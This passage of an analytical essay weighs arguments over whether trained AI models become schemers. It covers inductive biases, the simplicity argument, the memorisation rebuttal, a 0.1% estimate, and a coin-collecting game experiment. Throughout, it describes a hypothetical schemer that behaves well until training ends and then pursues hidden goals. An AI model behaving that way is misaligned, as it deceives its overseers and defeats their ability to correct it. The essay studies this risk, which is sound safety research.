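They also argue that inductive biases make scheming less likely. Networks favour functions whose outputs change slowly with their inputs, they say, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that training is over. This argument is weaker for language models, because a cue that is subtle in the text may make a large difference to a model's internal activity.

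Belrose and Pope make a parallel argument against the simplicity argument. They say an overfitted network could compute something simple, such as a constant, on every input outside its training set, so a preference for simplicity should produce overfitting too. But such a network would have to store its training answers. For the 992 sums, a plain list takes about 14,000 bits, far more than a short program for addition. A schemer can work out the right answers without storing them, so the comparison with overfitting does not refute the simplicity argument.

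"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" concludes that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't justify so low a figure without evidence that training is biased against producing schemers. The biases the paper cites are too loosely connected to scheming to provide that evidence.

A May 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, restates the argument in general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. For ordinary generalisation, researchers have found such a reason in experiments. Mingard and colleagues' small networks strongly favoured simple functions, and Marty and colleagues could predict when a network would switch from a simple feature to a better one. The fine-tuning experiments show that a model can learn bad behaviour that extends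 far beyond its training examples. None of these experiments compares the complexity of an intended goal with that of the machinery for deception in a large model.

A 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which came up in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's post, shows how designers can correct an ordinary shortcut. A program was trained on a video game in which it had to collect a coin, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Placing the coin at random in just a couple of per cent of the training games fixed this, because going right then failed in some of them. This would not remove a capable schemer, because it would collect the coin wherever it was until training ended.
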